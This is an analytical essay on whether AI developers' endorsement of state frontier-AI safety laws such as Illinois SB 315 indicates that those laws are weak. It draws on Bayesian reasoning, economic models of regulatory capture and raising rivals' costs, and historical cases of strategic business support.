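# What Incumbent AI Firms' Support for a Safety Law Reveals About Its Strength

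## What support, strength and evidence mean here

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents to the state. Some of the companies they cover asked legislators to pass them. Observers disagree about what to conclude from that support.

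Illinois Senate Bill 315 requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law, including whether they follow their own published safety plans. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, will have to pay for these audits, and both endorsed the bill in May 2026. Trade associations that speak for the wider technology industry opposed it. NetChoice (2026) told a House committee that the audit rule was an "impossible compliance burden" because nobody has yet written auditing standards for these developers' models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked the governor for a veto on much the same ground in its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State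 to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

### Three ways to read an endorsement

One reading is that the law must be weak, since a company is unlikely to ask for rules that hurt it. Several recent proposals have met similar suspicion. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that a different Illinois bill, which OpenAI backed, imposed "a very weak requirement" in exchange for near-total protection from liability. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made a similar complaint about a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. But both critics were judging what the proposals would do, and their verdicts would stand if no company had taken a position. Inferring that a law is weak from who supports it skips that assessment.

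On a second reading, the law is a barrier against rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means regulation made or applied to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Economists call the mechanism Sacks had in mind "raising rivals' costs", meaning that a firm can gain from a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens its competitors more.

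Or the company may mean what it says. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote that state's law, SB 53, praised Anthropic as a "courageous and steadfast champion" of safe innovation in a statement quoted by KQED. On December 2, 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) took the companies at their word, saying that the builders do not trust themselves to control what they are making. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted the column that morning and added that perhaps the companies just want to block new competitors.

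People who distrust AI companies often hold the first two readings together, taking an endorsement as a sign both that the law requires little and that it will keep competitors out. These readings are hard to reconcile, because a law can keep firms out only by imposing substantial expense or delay on them, which makes it demanding, at least for those firms.

Both claims can be true if the law burdens the endorser lightly and its rivals heavily. Anyone making that argument has to name the rivals. NetChoice warned that compliance burdens would fall hardest on start-ups and smaller companies, while "large incumbents" could absorb them. But the audit duty in SB 315 applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the argument about start-ups is weak for this bill. It would be stronger for a mid-sized developer nearing the threshold.

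Even if a company sincerely fears its own technology, its support for a safety law doesn't establish that the law is strong. The company might hold out for a strict law, or it might welcome any law as better than none.

### The parts of a law's strength

An *incumbent* is a firm already established in a market. In this debate, it means a developer of the most capable AI models, which a safety law would cover. Incumbents do not always take the same position. In 2026, Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months, as The Information reported in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

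The *strength* of a law, or its stringency, is how far its requirements move covered firms from what they would do without it, taking into account enforcement and any laws it displaces. Strength has several parts, and a bill can be strong in one and weak in another. The Senate-passed text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives an example of each part.

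The bill requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The bill sets no limit on how much of that risk a developer may take. NetChoice told the committee that the bill prohibited deploying models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but the Senate's text contains no such prohibition, which is a reason not to judge a bill by its opponents' description.

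The bill covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its heavier duties, including the audit, apply only to those above the revenue threshold.

The fight was mainly over outside verification. The auditor sees unredacted documents, cannot have a financial tie to the developer, and writes a report that the developer must publish with redactions. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) nonetheless calls the audit "relatively modest", because the auditor checks a company against the company's own framework and does not judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The audit therefore covers less when a developer's framework makes fewer commitments.

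A law's strength also depends on its penalties and its effect on liability. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company right at the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue; for the largest developers it is a much smaller share. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. A bill can also reduce liability. The bill that Weil criticised, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have freed a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, so long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A bill like that can have negative strength, because it can leave developers with less liability than they would face without it.

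A law's strength also depends on who can tighten it later. Under SB 315, a state agency will recommend updates each year from 2029, and only the legislature can adopt them. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53, it said regulators should be able to update the rules themselves.

The last consideration is which laws a bill displaces. SB 315 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago cannot write its own rules. The larger question is federal preemption, in which an act of Congress displaces state laws altogether. A federal act that copied California's duties and preempted all other state requirements would look like a new safety law, but it would cancel the Illinois audits.

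### Strong compared with what

The definition contains a comparison, and much of the disagreement about particular bills comes from people making different ones.

Compared with no law, SB 315 adds every duty just described. Compared with a copy of the older state laws, it adds less, but the addition matters: Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill's opponents agreed that it adds to those laws. NetChoice's veto request, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), says that the bill "goes materially further" than California and New York. But SB 315 is weaker than another bill in the Illinois House, which had added duties to protect children who use chatbots. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*,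 reports that Anthropic supported that bill too, and that the Senate sponsor had carried a version of it before she switched to SB 315, citing "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations. A company's *fallback* is what it expects to happen if a bill fails, and a company whose fallback is a stricter law can have good reason to endorse a bill that is strong by any other comparison.

Current practice is a trickier baseline because it may not last. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, but also that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their voluntary safety programs. If that is right, the law should be compared with what developers would be doing without it some years later, under more pressure. By that comparison, the law is stronger than it looks on the day of signing, when it seems to change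 nothing. Nobody can check this forecast yet.

The date of an endorsement matters too, because it determines which version of the bill the company supported. San Francisco Public Press found that SB 53 was at its strongest in July 2025 and that legislators had weakened it by September 5. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, so its endorsement is evidence about the weakened version.

None of these terms measures whether a law is good. CCIA complained that the audits in SB 315 could become "process for process's sake", costly for companies and useless to the public. CCIA may be wrong about Illinois, but a law like that is possible and would count as strong. A light disclosure rule might also prevent more harm than an elaborate one that nobody can follow.

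### Degrees of support

Companies say warm things about bills in many ways, and these differ in what they cost the company and in how much they can affect the outcome. From weakest to strongest:

1. *Praise after signature.* The outcome is fixed, so the praise risks nothing. An OpenAI vice president published an article of this kind in July 2026, Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*. OpenAI had already endorsed the bill in May, and the May statement is the one that carries information.
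2. *Neutrality.* The company says nothing, or says that it takes no position, while the bill can still fail. For a company that would otherwise have fought the bill, this is a real concession.
3. *Support for parts.* The company backs, say, incident reporting and stays silent on audits.
4. *Support if amended.* In 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it could not support his earlier bill, SB 1047, unless he changed it to avoid "rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome rules", as KQED reported. Support for parts and support if amended are both *conditional support*, and headlines often round them up to endorsement or down to opposition.
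5. *Full endorsement* of the text as it stands, before the vote.
6. *Spending money to pass the bill*, on lobbyists or advertising.

Spending on lobbyists is easy to misread because a lobbyist can work both to pass a bill and to soften it. Moore reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both retained lobbyists in Springfield, the Illinois capital. Legislators later amended SB 315 to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and confidential information, according to the Daily Herald, and also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. Spending counts as the strongest form of support only where there is some record of what it achieved.

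Opposition is also ambiguous, since much of it comes through trade associations. NetChoice states in its testimony that its views do not necessarily represent those of its members.

### How much an endorsement should move an opinion

Suppose someone has not read a bill and wants to know whether it is strong. Probability theory can specify exactly how much a company's endorsement should change their mind, based on how often companies support weak bills compared with how often they support strong ones. Arguments about motive usually leave out this comparison.

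The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the law is strong, divided by its probability if the law is weak. It multiplies the odds that the person started with:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(support if strong) / P(support if weak)

As an invented example, suppose that half of 200 bills are strong and half are weak, and that a company supports 30% of the strong bills and 60% of the weak ones. It then supports 30 strong bills and 60 weak ones, so a supported bill has a one-third chance of being strong. The formula gives the same result, since the ratio is 0.3/0.6, or one half, which turns prior odds of 1 to 1 into 1 to 2. Of the 110 bills the company does not support, 70 are strong, so an unsupported bill has about a 64% chance of being strong.

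If a company is twice as likely to back a weak bill as a strong one, its support is modest evidence that the bill is weak. A reader who thought the bill had a one-in-two chance of being strong would lower that to one in three.

If the company supported 60% of both strong and weak bills, the ratio would be 1 and its endorsement would give no information about a bill's strength. This could happen with a cynical company that endorses whatever is popular or a sincere one that prefers any law to none. If the two original rates were swapped, as the barrier reading would suggest, a supported bill would have a two-thirds chance of being strong. The weak-law and barrier readings therefore differ on whether the ratio is below or above 1, and insight into a chief executive's motives will not settle that without some idea of how often the company supports each kind of bill.

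Opposition also needs careful interpretation, because it is weak evidence of a bill's strength when the industry opposes strong and weak bills alike. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* describes an industry that lobbied against SB 53 even though it was weaker than the bill before it, and that rewrote its complaints to suit the new text.

The starting odds also matter. Under the illustrative rates, someone who has read a bill closely and puts the odds that it is strong at 9 to 1 (90%) should lower them only to 4.5 to 1 (about 82%) after learning of the endorsement.

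A second endorsement may add less evidence than the first. If OpenAI and Anthropic each followed the illustrative rates and decided independently, their joint support would halve the odds twice, leaving a one-in-five chance that the bill was strong. But both companies took part in the talks that produced SB 315 in Illinois. If the same thing persuaded both, the second endorsement adds little, and the chance stays close to one in three.

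## Economic models of firms that profit from regulation

Economists have known since at least the 1950s that a rule can raise a firm's production costs and still increase its profits, depending on how the rule affects everyone else in the market. If rules that raised a firm's costs always lowered its profits, a company that cared only about money would back only rules that required little of it, and its endorsement would be decent evidence that a law was weak.

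### Rules that an industry wants

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought them rare. An industry can ask the state for a subsidy, barriers to new firms, rules that restrict substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer barriers over cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. For example, American oil import quotas cost the public $5 billion a year or more. He thought refiners would have found half that sum in cash just as attractive if they had not had to share it with every new refinery.

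One of Stigler's examples is trucking. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Comparing states, Stigler found looser weight limits where railways ran mostly long hauls and had less to fear from trucks, where farmers owned many trucks, and where the roads were good. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. So both the railways and the farmers seem to have had influence. The case is a poor match for an AI company endorsing a safety bill, though, because the railways did not have to obey the limits on trucks.

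Stigler's article is now the standard citation for regulatory capture, but it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

In George Stigler's account, a political party grants regulation to an industry in exchange for votes and money. Sam Peltzman gave consumers more weight in 1976. In his model, a politician raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support from consumers as it gained from producers. The resulting price lies between the competitive price and the monopoly price. An industry that gets a rule this way has usually had to make concessions, so a law that a company supports can contain provisions the company would never have written.

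Neither model explains why a firm would welcome a limit on itself. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained this in 1975, and *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (Keohane, Revesz and Stavins, 1997) sets out their explanation in its simplest form. Many identical firms compete until none makes a profit, and they can pollute less only by producing less. The government then caps each firm's pollution, which also caps its output. Total output falls, so the price rises. Unless the cap is very severe, the new price exceeds each firm's average cost, and every firm earns a profit. The firms could in principle have got the same result by agreeing to produce less, but each would have been tempted to cheat, whereas the state enforces the cap.

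A pollution tax could cut output as much as limits do, but firms would have to pay it, so Buchanan and Tullock expected industry to prefer limits. Their theory also depends on firms having the political means to get what they prefer, a point Yohe restated in a reply, *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*. The profits last only as long as new firms stay out of the market. Keohane and colleagues think this helps explain why American pollution standards have usually been far stricter for new plants than for existing ones.

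### When a rule helps one group of firms

Buchanan and Tullock's model assumes identical firms, but critics of AI companies charge that a rule helps some firms at the expense of others. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) shows when that happens.

They divide an industry into two groups, A and B, which sell the same product at the same price, *p*. A single number, *r*, stands for how strict the regulation is. Raising *r* raises group B's costs and may raise group A's as well. If group A produces *a* units at a total cost of *A(a, r)*, its profit is

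profit of A = p × a − A(a, r)

Now suppose the government tightens the rule slightly. The price changes, A's costs change, and A may also want to produce a little more or less. That last adjustment has almost no effect on profit, because A was already producing up to the point where one more unit would cost as much as it sold for. This leaves

change in A's profit = a × (change in price) − (change in A's total cost at its existing output)

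Dividing by *a* shows that A gains only if the price rises by more than A's average cost. The same test applies to group B.

An invented market illustrates the condition. A leading firm makes 100 units, its maximum, at a cost of $6 each. Its rivals all have costs of $10 a unit and can expand or shrink freely, so the price is $10 and they break even. Buyers want 150 units at that price, and five fewer for each dollar it rises. The leader earns $4 on each unit, or $400 in total.

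A safety rule then adds $4 to the cost of each unit the rivals make and $1.50 to the cost of each unit the leader makes. The rivals cannot keep selling below $14, so the price rises to $14. The leader's margin grows from $4 to $6.50, and its profit rises from $400 to $650 at the buyers' expense. Even though its costs have gone up by a quarter, the leader would be foolish to oppose the rule on grounds of cost.

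The price went up by $4 because the rivals were the *marginal producers*, the firms making the most expensive units that buyers still want. The price has to cover the cost of those units, so their cost sets the price for everyone. Raising other producers' costs doesn't help the leader. If one rival had been able to make a few units at $5, an extra $4 on each would have taken most of that rival's profit without changing the price.

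The leader can gain from a rule that burdens no other firm if some of its own units are the marginal ones, because raising the cost of those units raises the price it receives for the rest. Salop and colleagues point out that the leader and its rivals can both profit this way, with the rule acting as a substitute for a cartel agreement, as in Buchanan and Tullock's model. A whole industry could therefore support a costly law. A single firm large enough to set the market price doesn't need such a rule, since it can already restrict its own output. It gains only if the rule raises its rivals' marginal costs by more than its own average cost.

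Customers limit all of these gains. In the invented market the rivals pass on their whole cost increase, because they can all drop output freely until the price covers their costs. More often, supply responds only partly to price, and then the outcome depends on how easily buyers can do without the product. Economists measure this by the *elasticity* of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Supply has an elasticity too. When it is the same for both groups, the model gives

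price rise = average rise in marginal cost ÷ (1 + demand elasticity ÷ supply elasticity)

where the average weights each group by its market share. The formula is exact for small changes and a rough guide for larger ones. Suppose marginal costs rise by $6 on average. If supply is twice as elastic as demand, the price rises by 6 ÷ 1.5, or $4, and a leader whose average cost has gone up by $1.50 gains as before. If demand is three times as elastic as supply, the price rises by 6 ÷ 4, or $1.50, and the leader only breaks even. With demand any more elastic than that, it loses.

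### Making the rule stricter

A leader that gains from a mild rule may gain more from a strict one, up to a point. In the invented market, let *r* = 1 be the rule just described. The rule's costs rise in proportion to *r*, so each increase of 1 adds $4 per unit for the rivals and $1.50 for the leader.

| Strictness (r) | Price | Rivals' output | Leader's cost per unit | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
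| 0 (no rule) | $10 | 50 | $6.00 | $400 |
| 1 | $14 | 30 | $7.50 | $650 |
| 2 | $18 | 10 | $9.00 | $900 |
| 2.5 | $20 | 0 | $9.75 | $1,025 |
| 4 | $20 | 0 | $12.00 | $800 |
| 6 | $20 | 0 | $15.00 | $500 |
| 7 | $20 | 0 | $16.50 | $350 |

The leader's profit rises until *r* = 2.5. At that point the price has reached $20, buyers want only the leader's 100 units, and the last rival has left. With no rivals whose costs could push the price higher, further increases in *r* raise the leader's costs without raising its revenue. Past about *r* = 6.7, the leader is worse off than with no rule.

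The table assumes that the leader takes the market price as given. If it could set its own price after the rivals had gone, its profit would be slightly higher, peaking near *r* = 3 at about $1,035, but would rise and fall in much the same way. If demand were more elastic, profit would peak at a lower *r*. For example, if buyers bought 20 fewer units for every extra dollar instead of five fewer, the rivals would be gone by the time the price reached $12.50.

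A leader facing a bill at *r* = 4 would prefer it to no law, but would make more money if legislators softened it to 2.5. It could therefore lobby to weaken the bill and then endorse whatever passed without contradicting itself. A leader facing a bill at *r* = 1 would want it tightened. Under this model, self-interest might therefore lead a firm to push for a stricter law, although people usually suspect company lobbyists only of trying to weaken laws.

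### Equal costs that fall unequally

So far the rule has added to the cost of every unit. Much of what a safety law requires is closer to a *fixed cost*, which does not grow with output. An annual audit is an example if the fee is about the same for a company with a million customers as for one with a hundred million.

A fixed cost has no effect on the price as long as every firm stays in business, because it doesn't change what one more unit costs to make. It matters when firms decide whether to stay or enter. A firm will enter only if it can cover its whole average cost, so Salop and colleagues treat a newcomer's average cost the way they treat an existing firm's marginal cost.

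In this example the leader and the buyers are the same, but the rivals are five small firms that make ten units each. Each small firm spends $8 a unit plus $20 in overheads, which comes to $10 a unit, so it just breaks even at the original price. The government now requires every firm to pay $40 a year for an audit. This adds 40 cents a unit to the leader's costs and $4 a unit to a small firm's, so a small firm needs a price of $14 to survive.

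At a price of $10, all five small firms would lose money, so two of them leave. Supply falls to 130 units and the price rises to $14, just enough to keep the other three in business. The law treats all six firms identically, but the leader collects an extra $400 from buyers and, after paying its $40 compliance cost, ends with a profit of $760.

This result depends on the small firms' thin margins. If each had been making $50 a year before the audit rule, all five would have paid the fee and stayed. Supply would not have fallen, the price would still be $10, and the leader would be $40 poorer. An argument that a fixed compliance cost protects incumbents therefore needs evidence that the cost is large enough to make at least one firm leave the market or stay out of it.

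Peltzman later gave two examples of heavy fixed costs, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, which large established companies can bear far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, which Congress meant to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman argued that a rule can do some good for health or safety and also reduce competition.

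Keeping newcomers out can be worth a great deal to an incumbent. Rasmusen and Zupan (1991), in *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy*, consider a firm with costs of $2 a unit, selling to buyers whose demand follows *P* = 10 − 2*Q*. As the only seller, it sells two units at $6 each and makes a profit of $8. When ten competitors with the same costs arrive, the price falls to $2 and the profit disappears. A subsidy open to everyone would not restore the profit, because competing firms would pass the money on to buyers. A complete barrier to entry would preserve the whole $8. In their model the barrier costs the incumbent nothing, but even if the same law charged it $7 a year, it would still be $1 better off than under open competition.

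### What can be inferred from support

A firm that cares only about profit will prefer a rule to no rule only if it expects its gains to at least cover its costs. Its support therefore implies a limit on the *net* cost to that firm, but not on the gross cost, and implies very little about the burden on anyone else. In the invented market, a person who knows only that the leader supports the rule can infer that *r* is below about 6.7. That range includes *r* = 6, where the leader's costs are two and a half times as high as without the rule and every rival has closed. A law's strength depends on the gross burden, so a profit-seeking company may support a strict law.

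The models do not determine whether the likelihood ratio for an endorsement is above or below 1, because that depends on where proposed bills tend to fall on the leader's profit curve. If most are mild enough to lie on the rising part of the curve, the leader will favour the stricter ones, but if many lie beyond the peak, it will favour milder ones. The ratio can also differ between two companies for the same bill, since one may find compliance cheaper than the other.

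Silence from the burdened firms is not very informative either, because marginal producers earn little or no profit and so lose little when a rule drives them out. Salop and colleagues describe shutting out potential entrants as a "better buy" than restraining established rivals. A firm that has already sunk money into the industry will spend heavily to defend that investment, while a potential entrant has less to lose. Many future entrants also do not exist yet, so they cannot lobby.

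Opposition can still shape which rule a leader asks for. In one of their examples, group A chooses between a rule that earns it 100 and costs group B 80, and another that earns it 90 and costs B 50. If A can win merely by threatening to outspend B, it picks the first. If it actually has to spend as much as B stands to lose, it nets 20 from the first rule and 40 from the second, so it picks the second. The leader therefore has reason to prefer rules that hurt its rivals less when they can fight back.

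None of this establishes that a given law exists because somebody profits from it. Salop and colleagues also consider "market failure", the explanation that a law corrects a harm private firms have too little reason to prevent, and they stress that both explanations can be true of the same rule. A regulation can make consumers better off and also enrich some producers. *Pollution Regulation of Competitive Markets*, a later paper, proves in a model that well-chosen pollution rules can cut pollution, raise firms' profits and leave consumers better off.

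The 1984 model can be used to reject the explanation that a firm supports a rule because it would profit from it. If the rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs enough to lift the price, that explanation fails, whatever the firm's reputation. According to the 1984 paper, this would still not prove that the rule corrects a market failure. If the rule could raise rivals' costs that much, this shows only that the firm could profit, not that profit was its reason for supporting the rule.

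For a long time, there was little evidence that firms behave this way. Keohane and colleagues wrote in 1997 that direct tests of what regulation firms demand were almost nonexistent. They also cited contrary evidence from Leone and Jackson, who found that legislators with a paper producer in their district voted against water pollution controls whether the producer stood to gain or lose relative to its competitors. Perhaps those producers could not tell in advance how regulators would apply the law. Researchers have since turned to lobbying records for better evidence.

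### Where the models stop applying

The analysis above assumes that firms compete on price with products that buyers treat as interchangeable. It is harder to apply where a competitor gives its product away, as some AI developers do with models that anyone can download, because the rule then has no price to push up. The analysis also assumes that the rule doesn't make the product more attractive. Salop and colleagues set aside the possibility that costlier production improves quality and so raises demand. That is a large omission for a safety law, because if audits made hospitals and banks more willing to buy AI systems, a developer could gain from a strict law without harming any rival. Finally, the ceiling on net cost holds only for a firm that puts profit first. A company willing to lose money for the sake of safety might support a law whose net cost exceeds that ceiling.

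The assumption that matters most for AI bills is that the rule covers the rivals. Suppose the invented market's rule at *r* = 1 exempts them. Their costs stay at $10, so the price stays at $10. The leader still pays an extra $1.50 a unit, and its profit falls from $400 to $250. The leader's profit now has no peak and keeps falling as the rule gets stricter. The audit rule also fails as a barrier if small firms are exempt, because no firm leaves the market and the leader loses $40.

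Politics often favors exemptions for small firms. Stigler noticed that small firms get more from regulation than their market share would suggest. The original oil import quotas equaled 11.4% of the oil processed each day for the smallest refineries and 3.8% for the largest. The revenue threshold for audits in Illinois similarly favors smaller firms.

A leading AI firm can still gain from a law that exempts some of its competitors. If the exempt firms' models are poor substitutes for the best ones, they do not set the price of the best models, and the leader can benefit when the law raises another large developer's costs. If the exempt firms do set the price, the leader cannot profit by raising their costs. It may still endorse the law because it expects its own burden to be small, or expects to sell more because customers trust audited products. It may also be accepting a loss, for the sake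 of safety or because it expects something worse if the bill fails.

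## Political models of why firms endorse bills

A company can lose money under a bill and still have good political reasons to support it. Legislators may be about to pass something worse, or an endorsement may get the company into negotiations over the bill's details. Political scientists have debated such cases for decades, mostly in welfare and climate policy. Some have checked archives to see what business groups said in private.

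### Partners with different motives

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) named the most familiar pattern after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The Baptists give politicians a public reason to act, which lets them pass the law while also rewarding a well-organized group that stands to profit. Regulators are also content because a flat ban is easy to administer.

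Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had first believed that regulators wrote wasteful rules because they knew too little economics. In 1976 he took a job reviewing proposed federal regulations and found that many regulators understood economics well, and that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in eliminating costly rules. One such rule required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a plant-wide target would have achieved as much for less money. Uniform rules are easier for regulators, and they can protect a firm that can meet them more easily than its competitors can.

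Bootleggers' support for a law doesn't show whether the law is strict. They would profit more from a Sunday law that closed every bar than from one that left half of them open, so they and the Baptists both prefer the broader ban. They disagree about enforcement, because the Baptists also want the sheriff to stop illegal sales. An AI company in the bootleggers' position might support demanding duties in a bill and then oppose funding for the agency that checks compliance. The comparison is loose, because an AI company has to obey the law it endorses, whereas bootleggers make their living by breaking it.

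*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper that draws on its author's experience in several administrations, calls the pattern universal. If that is right, finding someone who profits from a rule is almost no evidence of how strong the rule is, because someone profits from strong and weak rules alike, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

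### Support as a second choice

A company that expects to lose a fight over a bill may support the version it dislikes least. This strategic accommodation makes public positions hard to interpret, because what a group asks for may reflect its estimate of what it can get. Hacker and Pierson (2002) call this difficulty "the problem of preferences" in *Business Power and Social Policy*.

If five possible laws are numbered from 1 (mildest) to 5 (strictest), a company that would rather have no law will back 1 when legislators are choosing between 1 and 2, and 4 when they are choosing between 4 and 5. Someone who sees only the endorsement can tell that the company preferred the milder of two bills, but not where those bills were on the scale.

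Hacker and Pierson studied American employers and the welfare state. Many employers who opposed Social Security in 1935 later accepted it, but their later acceptance does not show that they wanted it in 1935. Hacker and Pierson do accept that employers sometimes wanted reform. When the National Association of Manufacturers surveyed 25,000 employers in 1910, 95% favored automatic compensation for workplace accidents, because lawsuits by injured workers were expensive and unpredictable. The state laws that followed were mild enough that local firms could stay profitable even if other states passed no such laws.

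Other scholars think genuine support has been much more common. Peter Swenson, a political scientist at Yale, has argued that large employers often wanted social programs, partly because a public program removed the advantage smaller competitors gained by offering no benefits. The two sides disagreed over Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans that Congress passed in 1965.

*The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman 2012) uses the papers of NAM, the US Chamber of Commerce and two leading congressmen, and President Johnson's recorded telephone calls. Through most of 1964, both business groups opposed Medicare in any form. In September, NAM told its field staff to organize "MAXIMUM COMMUNICATION" to Congress against it. After the Democrats won the November election by a landslide, NAM met later that month with executives of several large companies, described the situation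 as "unfavorable", and urged its members to back a voluntary insurance plan from John Byrnes, the senior Republican on the House committee that handled the bill. If Medicare was inevitable, members could at least argue for financing it separately from Social Security.

The following February a NAM benefits supervisor wrote to Byrnes that five features of his plan could be "strongly supported by industry". Swenson cited this letter as evidence that business wanted the program. Broockman points out that the supervisor was comparing all five features with the Johnson administration's bill, not with having no program. He adds that preferring one plan to a worse one does not mean wanting either.

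Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, answered that national associations often failed to speak for business. He found support among large corporations and argued that it was genuine. His evidence included a 1964 memo in the United Auto Workers' files on what the three big carmakers could save under Medicare. He also objected that the supervisor who wrote to Byrnes was not stating NAM's official position. Chapin (2019) agreed with Swenson that trade associations often opposed reform without strong support from their members. Swenson also claimed that business had no worse alternative to fear, which is harder to accept because NAM treated the administration's bill as a worse alternative in its own records.

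Broockman seems to be right about the two associations, though he concedes that they may not have represented all businesses. Swenson may well be right about some large manufacturers. Broockman's method is sound either way. Both theories predict that businesses would express support after November 1964, so those statements cannot be used to choose between the theories. Researchers can distinguish them by looking at how a group's position changes as the threat or the audience changes, as Broockman argued again in a reply to Swenson, *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*.

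This insincere support backfired by contributing to a much larger law. Wilbur Mills, who chaired the committee, unexpectedly combined the administration's hospital insurance with Byrnes's plan and with a program of aid for the poor that the American Medical Association had proposed as a substitute. Opponents of the administration's bill had complained that it did too little, so they had trouble arguing against one that did more.

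Scholars have had a similar argument about climate policy. In 2009, the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition that included oil, coal, car and electricity companies, lobbied Congress for a cap-and-trade program, which would limit total emissions and let firms trade permits. The House passed a bill 219–212, but the Senate's version died without a vote in 2010. In *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, a case study of that fight, Grumbach (2015) concludes that industry mobilized mainly to keep the status quo, and joined the coalition to shape a law that might be inevitable. The political scientist Irja Vormedal replied in *A Snowball's Chance in Hell*, a post for Cambridge University Press, that business backing for climate action grew after the bill had failed, and that many large companies, including ExxonMobil, urged President Trump in 2017 to stay in the Paris Agreement.

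Vormedal applies the right test, since purely strategic support should fade along with the threat. But the 2017 letters came from a different set of companies, and signing required little of them. Interests had also shifted by then, as Vormedal notes that oil companies had invested heavily in natural gas, which gains customers when a carbon price makes coal more expensive. So the coalition's support in 2009 could have been strategic even if later support was sincere.

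### The fallback rule

Strategic accommodation can be written as a rule. A company supports a bill when

cost of the bill − gain in reputation < expected cost of the fallback

Suppose a bill would cost a company $40 million and endorsing it would do nothing for the company's reputation. If the bill fails, there is a 25% chance of a stricter law that would cost the company $300 million, and otherwise there will be no law. The expected cost if the bill fails is therefore 0.25 × $300 million, or $75 million, so the company supports the bill. Then an election lowers the chance of the stricter law to 10%. The expected cost if the bill fails drops to $30 million, and the company now opposes the bill, even though its text and strength haven't changed. The company switches from support to opposition when the chance of the stricter law falls below about 13% (40 ÷ 300).

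At a 25% chance, the company would back any bill that cost it less than $75 million, including one nearly twice as expensive as this. A profit-seeking company that prefers a bill to no law must expect the bill to leave it no worse off, whereas one that endorses reluctantly may be accepting a heavy burden to avoid a heavier one. Showing that a company endorsed a law reluctantly is therefore a poor way to argue that the law is weak, and may even suggest that it is strong.

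The rule assumes that passing the bill removes the threat. In 1960, doctors and business groups backed a modest medical aid program for the poor to try to prevent Medicare, but Congress passed Medicare five years later anyway. Suppose the $40 million bill would only reduce the chance of the $300 million law from 25% to 15%, and that the stricter law would replace the milder one. The company would then expect to pay 0.85 × $40 million + 0.15 × $300 million, or $79 million, if the bill passed, and $75 million if it failed, so it should oppose the bill. This is one reason companies value preemption, which can permanently block the stricter law.

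The rule also assumes that the endorsement decides the outcome, when it usually shifts the odds a little. If *d* is the amount by which an endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing, then

gain from endorsing = d × (expected cost of the fallback − cost of the bill) + gain in reputation

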